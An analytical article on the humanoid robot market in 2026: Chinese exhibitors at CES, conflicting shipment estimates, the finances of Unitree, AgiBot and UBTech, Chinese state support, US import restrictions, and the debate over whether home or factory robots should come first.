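Most of the companies showing humanoids alongside Atlas at CES in January 2026 were Chinese. The show listed 38 companies in its humanoid category, 21 of them from China, according to Gasgoo's *The tech extravaganza becomes home turf*. China's share of all robotics exhibitors was smaller, at 149 of 598. The trade site CNMRA gives the same figures but says more than 38 companies may have brought humanoids.

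### What the robots did on the show floor

Chinese robots played table tennis, swept floors and practised kung fu, according to Bloomberg's *China's Humanoids Were Everywhere at America's Top Tech Show* (2026). Others danced or sparred. Semafor's *Chinese robots on display at CES* (2026) adds that humanoids at the show poured coffee, folded laundry and dealt cards, at times "painfully slowly". LG's two-armed, wheeled home robot, CLOiD, was just as slow handling a towel.

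A few exhibitors showed factory work. The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center brought several of its Tiangong robots, which share a single "brain" and do repetitive assembly jobs, according to 21st Century Tech Blog's *CES 2026 Lists 38 Companies In The Humanoid Robotics Category*.

Atlas sorted its roof mouldings autonomously, but Bloomberg and Semafor don't say how the other companies controlled their robots, so it is hard to judge what those demonstrations prove. A robot that pours coffee slowly, for example, could be running a cautious control policy or be controlled remotely by a person wearing a headset.

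A robot needs neither an operator nor much intelligence to dance or perform a kung fu routine. It can do so without seeing anything, as the Unitree G1 did with a table tennis routine in the *ZEST* tests. Laundry is a better test of intelligence because a shirt rarely lands in the same shape twice, so the robot or a hidden operator has to look at it and decide where to grip.

The Shanghai company AgiBot made its American debut at the show with more than 5,100 robots already shipped, according to a headline in The Robot Report. AgiBot's press release, carried by AAP as *AGIBOT's Humanoid Robots Take Home Multiple Best of CES 2026 Awards*, cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that it shipped 5,168 robots in 2025, and ranks the company first in the world. The release lists uses for the robots including reception work, entertainment, manufacturing, sorting, security patrols, data collection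 and research.

In Yicai Global's *Over 10 Chinese Embodied Intelligence Developers to Participate in CES 2026*, Chinese exhibitors said they mainly wanted overseas exposure and firm orders. Unitree, AgiBot's main rival, sold everything on its small stand at the 2025 show.

### How many humanoids did China ship?

Five organisations counted humanoid shipments for the first half of 2026, and the highest count is about twice the lowest.

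| Who counted | What they counted | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | Worldwide | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | Worldwide | More than 22,000 |
| IDC | Worldwide | Nearly 25,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, China | Chinese makers only | More than 30,000 |
| Zhang Feng's industry group, China | China only | More than 40,000 |

Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports the IDC figure, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports Zhang's, and ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports the other three. The two Chinese groups each count more robots in China alone than the research firms count worldwide.

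廖 notes that Zhang's group didn't disclose how it counted. The groups may disagree about whether a knee-high teaching robot or a humanoid torso on wheels is a humanoid, and about whether a robot counts as shipped when it leaves the factory or when the customer accepts it. Unitree's listing prospectus shows that the second choice makes a small difference. In 2025 the company built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, partly because some customers had not accepted theirs by the end of the year.

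Estimates of China's share also conflict. Zhang's group puts it at 97%, and TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives the same share for Chinese manufacturers. IDC's figure is 77.9%. IDC may have counted robots sold in China rather than robots made there, in which case the remaining 22% could include Chinese exports.

By every count, shipments grew very fast. *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan, 2026) reports that about 15,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in all of 2025, and even the lowest count for the first half of 2026 is higher. Boston Dynamics was making four Atlas robots a month that spring.

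### Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech

Unitree, in Hangzhou, makes four-legged robots and fairly small, cheap humanoids. AgiBot sells a wider range of humanoids. UBTech, in Shenzhen, concentrates on full-size humanoids for industry.

| | Unitree | AgiBot | UBTech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids in 2025 | 5,511 shipped | About 5,168 shipped | 1,079 full-size robots sold |
| Latest figure | Roughly 7,000 shipped in the first half of 2026 (estimate) | 8,600 to 9,700 shipped in the first half of 2026 | Capacity for more than 6,000 a year at the end of 2025 |
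| Price | $16,000 for the G1 and $5,900 for the smaller R1, at launch | About $31,000 in revenue per robot | About $114,000 in revenue per robot |
| Main uses | Research, teaching and shows | Reception, entertainment, sorting and data collection | Trials in car plants and other factories, logistics and data collection |

AgiBot's claim to first place in 2025 is doubtful because Unitree's own figure for that year is higher than Omdia's estimate for AgiBot. AgiBot clearly led in the first half of 2026. Citing Counterpoint, it said it shipped 9,700 humanoids and had 43.1% of the world market, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). IDC put AgiBot's shipments at more than 8,600 and its share at about 35%. ChinaTechNews reports that AgiBot and Unitree together had about three-quarters of the market. Based on Counterpoint's figures,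 Unitree's share would then be roughly 32%, or 7,000 robots.

At its pace in the first half of 2026, AgiBot would need about 15 months to build as many robots as Hyundai has ordered from Boston Dynamics. Most of AgiBot's robots would be less capable than Atlas, but the company already has much of the experience in purchasing, assembly and quality control that Hyundai still has to gain with humanoids.

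The revenue-per-robot figures are only rough guides to price, since they divide a company's income by its shipments and some of that income comes from services. *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (孙, 2026) reported in June that prices were falling steeply in the commercial and industrial markets. But AgiBot's revenue per robot rose slightly, from about 203,000 yuan in 2025 to about 206,000 in the first half of 2026. The company may have cut prices while selling more of its expensive models or more services.

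UBTech's figure is the most relevant to Atlas, because its robots are full-size and meant for factories. UBTech takes in about $114,000 per robot, a little less than the $130,000 to $140,000 that an early Atlas is expected to cost to build. Full-size industrial humanoids therefore seem expensive in China too, and the very low Chinese prices are mostly for smaller robots that couldn't lift a car wheel.

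Unitree is also profitable, which is rare in this business. It earned 387 million yuan (about $58 million) on revenue of 1.8 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, although those figures include its four-legged robots. Boston Dynamics lost about $390 million in 2025.

### Why a shipment is not a job

Robert Playter, who still ran Boston Dynamics at the time of CES, complained to Crowe that most humanoid companies were giving demonstrations or selling robots as platforms, "hoping someone else solves the applications". He was describing his competitors, but the criticism fits much of the Chinese market.

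A university that buys a G1 for research needs it to walk and accept new software. A theme park needs a robot that can dance for a few minutes at a time. Neither needs a robot that places a part correctly 99.7% of the time, so their orders are good evidence that the robots are affordable and work well enough for those uses, but weak evidence that the robots could replace a production-line worker.

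Data-collection centres, where operators record training data much as Atlas's trainers do in Georgia, are harder to assess. The work is useful, but the buyer is often connected to the seller. Local governments could provide 80% to 90% of the initial investment in some joint ventures with robot makers, according to a person close to investors cited in *China slows humanoid robot IPO rush as hype outruns reality* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

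Suppose a city puts 85 million yuan into such a centre and a robot maker puts in 15 million. If the centre then spends 60 million on the maker's robots, the maker reports sales worth four times its investment, even though no independent customer has judged the robots worth the price. The same person estimated that some companies' valuations could fall by 60% to 70% without the revenue linked to these centres.

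In a September post, Shao Tianlan, chief executive of the robotics company Mech-Mind, similarly alleged that some highly valued firms depended on data centres and deals with related parties as they hurried to list their shares. He named no companies in the remarks Reuters reported, and he competes with such firms for investors. But Chinese regulators were also asking where the revenue came from.

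Boston Dynamics would also do poorly by this standard, because none of the Atlas deliveries it planned for 2026 counts as factory work or as a sale to an unrelated manufacturer. The difference is that nobody presents those few robots as proof of a large market.

Some Chinese humanoids work in factories. 廖 reports that UBTech's Walker S robots have handled, sorted, assembled and inspected parts on trial production lines, and that several exhibitors at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August said they were running trials with manufacturers. Those trials cover more kinds of work than Figure's at BMW, but 廖 gives no cycle times, success rates or counts of human interventions.

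### State support and official warnings

China's government treats "embodied intelligence", its term for AI that senses and acts in the physical world, as a strategic industry. In January Playter told CBS that the Chinese government "has a mission to win the robotics race". The Robot Report wrote that he believed Boston Dynamics was still ahead technically but could fall behind "simply through the scale of investment".

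Both halves of his remark are plausible. Atlas is strong, and its live sorting demonstration was more convincing than a dance, but nobody can rank the companies' robots properly because they rarely try the same job under the same conditions. The claim about investment is easier to check. According to Semafor, Chinese robotics startups had 3.5 times as many funding rounds as American ones in 2025. That ratio probably overstates the gap in money, because it counts deals rather than dollars and a single American round can be very large.

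Some public support goes to things every maker needs. Global Times' *China requires robotics industry development to suit local conditions* (2026) reports on remarks made in August 2026 by Li Chao, a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Li said the government would build a system for collecting high-quality data from real robots to relieve the industry's "data hunger", and would encourage companies to open real workplaces to the robots. 第一财经 (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, reports that the agency also plans training sites and common technical standards, so that software written for one robot can be moved to another more cheaply. A draft national plan calls for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028.

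This could help with the shortage of recordings that holds back Atlas and its rivals. A single company can rarely afford to record every kind of job, and has little reason to pay for data that its competitors will use. A government can do both, though the data it collects may not be useful.

Officials also worry that too many companies are doing the same thing. At the same briefing, Li urged local governments and companies to avoid blindly copying others or rushing into robots, and to build on their regions' strengths. In November 2025, when China had more than 150 humanoid makers, she had already warned of the risk of a bubble.

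Unitree's shares rose more than fivefold when it listed in Shanghai in August 2026, then fell 55% from their peak within about a month. This swing gave regulators a reason to act, and AsiaOne reports that they used informal guidance to hold back other humanoid companies' listings. One source said the listings had effectively been frozen, while another called it a slowdown, not a ban. At least half a dozen companies, including AgiBot, were preparing to go public.

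A slowdown in listings makes it harder for companies to raise money based on sales to government-backed centres, which should push them towards customers who need robots to do work. It doesn't mean that China is giving up on humanoids. A senior banker quoted in the same report wanted to know whether the robots were working in factories or just dancing, and thought that "the volume hasn't really caught up with the hype".

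### American restrictions

Six months after Chinese makers came to Las Vegas looking for orders, the United States closed its market to their new models. On July 28, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of products that it considers a security risk. Most electronic devices need the agency's authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the US, and products on the list cannot get it, according to the FCC's *FACT SHEET* (2026). National security agencies had warned that foreign governments could take control of such robots remotely or use them to spy on Americans.

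The ban has large gaps. Shops can keep selling models that the FCC had already approved, and owners can keep using them. It also doesn't affect purchases by the federal government. In *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, the law firm Morrison Foerster expects the main effect to come when makers update their robots, because even a small change to an approved model may need new permission. Companies in this field replace their robots every year or two, so old approvals will soon lose their value.

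The rule covers mobile robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) and have sensors, a network connection and software to control them. It exempts fixed industrial arms. It applies to robots from every country, whoever owns the maker, so it matters for Atlas as well. To count as American, a robot has to be made in the US, and

cost of American components ÷ cost of all components > 65%

The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Boston Dynamics builds Atlas in Massachusetts, but the actuators, which make up roughly 70% of the cost of its parts, come from Hyundai Mobis. If Hyundai Mobis made them in South Korea, the American share could not exceed about 30%. The planned actuator plant in the United States would solve most of this problem from 2028. Until then, Boston Dynamics might qualify for the waiver that exempts off-the-shelf products from the components test, or it might ask the Department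 of War for a conditional approval. Morrison Foerster says a company that relies heavily on Chinese parts is very unlikely to get a conditional approval.

Congress has considered narrower measures aimed at China. In July the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop the military from using Chinese robots (Chen, 2026, *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*). The bill, which still needed the Senate's approval, would close part of the gap that the FCC left for federal buyers. Another proposal, the GUARD Act, would keep Chinese humanoids and four-legged robots out of critical infrastructure (IANS, 2026, *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security*). Michael Robbins, who heads a trade association for makers of uncrewed vehicles, told a House hearing that China was repeating the strategy it had used to dominate the drone market. His members would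 benefit from less competition, but the comparison with drones is fair.

Tariffs are the third tool. Chinese robots already faced some by June 2026, according to Global Times' *US commerce secretary reportedly signals possible action on Chinese robots after review* (2026). President Trump ordered trade talks instead of new tariffs in The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026), a proclamation published on October 28. Stan (2026) reports in *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says* that tariffs could follow after 180 days, in late April 2027.

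Brendan Schulman, who runs government relations at Boston Dynamics, called the decision a strong sign of support for an American supply chain, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 (2026). In the same article, Robert Little, a former robotics strategist at the parts supplier Novanta, worried most about the shortage of American-made sensors, actuators and precision gears. A tariff on finished robots would protect Boston Dynamics, but a tariff on parts could raise the cost of building Atlas.

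Kangyuxiao Li, an analyst at Morningstar, told Chan that the FCC ban would protect American makers from price competition but would do little to slow China, which has a large home market and can export elsewhere. That seems right, but the ban may also make research in the US more expensive, because a cheap humanoid is useful to a laboratory wherever it comes from. Boston Dynamics' own staff worked with a Chinese G1 in the *ZEST* project.

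### Homes or factories first?

LG's CLOiD and several other robots at CES were meant for homes. Playter told Crowe that starting with homes was "the wrong strategy", because humanoids cost too much, can do too little and have no suitable safety standards. He wants to sell to homes eventually, and said he looked forward to a robot helping him out of bed in 20 years.

The best-known company taking the opposite view is 1X, a Norwegian-American maker whose humanoid, NEO, costs $20,000 or $499 a month. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has argued that a robot needs to live among people to become generally intelligent, because a home has far more varied situations than a repetitive factory job. Toyota Research Institute's results with more varied data give his argument some support.

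Playter has the better argument on cost. NEO is much cheaper than Atlas, but a home doesn't have enough work to keep an expensive machine busy. If NEO did an hour of useful work a day for three years, its $20,000 price would come to about $18 an hour. A $130,000 Atlas that worked two factory shifts for three years would cost about $11 an hour before upkeep.

Factory work is harder for a robot than housework in some ways and easier in others. A factory needs a robot to be quick and almost never wrong, whereas a badly folded towel does little harm. But a factory can give the robot one job, with the same parts in the same kind of container, and keep visitors away. A home robot has to deal with pets, stairs, toys on the floor and a rearranged kitchen. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, reports that NEO's new hands can sense touch, control their force and resist water, but that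 the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

1X tries to make NEO safe by making it light and soft. NEO weighs about 30 kilograms and is shorter than the 90-kilogram production Atlas, so it would release less than a third as much energy in a fall. That greatly reduces the danger, but a 30-kilogram robot can still badly hurt a toddler if it falls on one. The unfinished ISO standard covers only industrial robots, so it won't define what is safe around children at home.

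NEO's progress in 2026 mostly supports Playter. In July, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reported that NEO would reach American homes towards the end of the year and remote operators would control it at first because it could not yet work fully autonomously. In late October, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра (2026) reported that the robot was on sale but still relied on an operator in a virtual-reality headset. Nobody has reported how many NEOs 1X has delivered, or how much of their work they do without an operator.

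The operators are also part of 1X's plan, because the chores they do can supply training data. In effect, 1X's customers pay for these recordings, while Boston Dynamics has to fund its own. The customers also let a stranger see inside their homes, which Mielnik says has raised doubts about privacy.

This can't last as a way of doing housework. If an operator costs $15 an hour, a $499 monthly subscription pays for about 33 hours a month, or a little over an hour a day, and leaves no money to pay for the robot.
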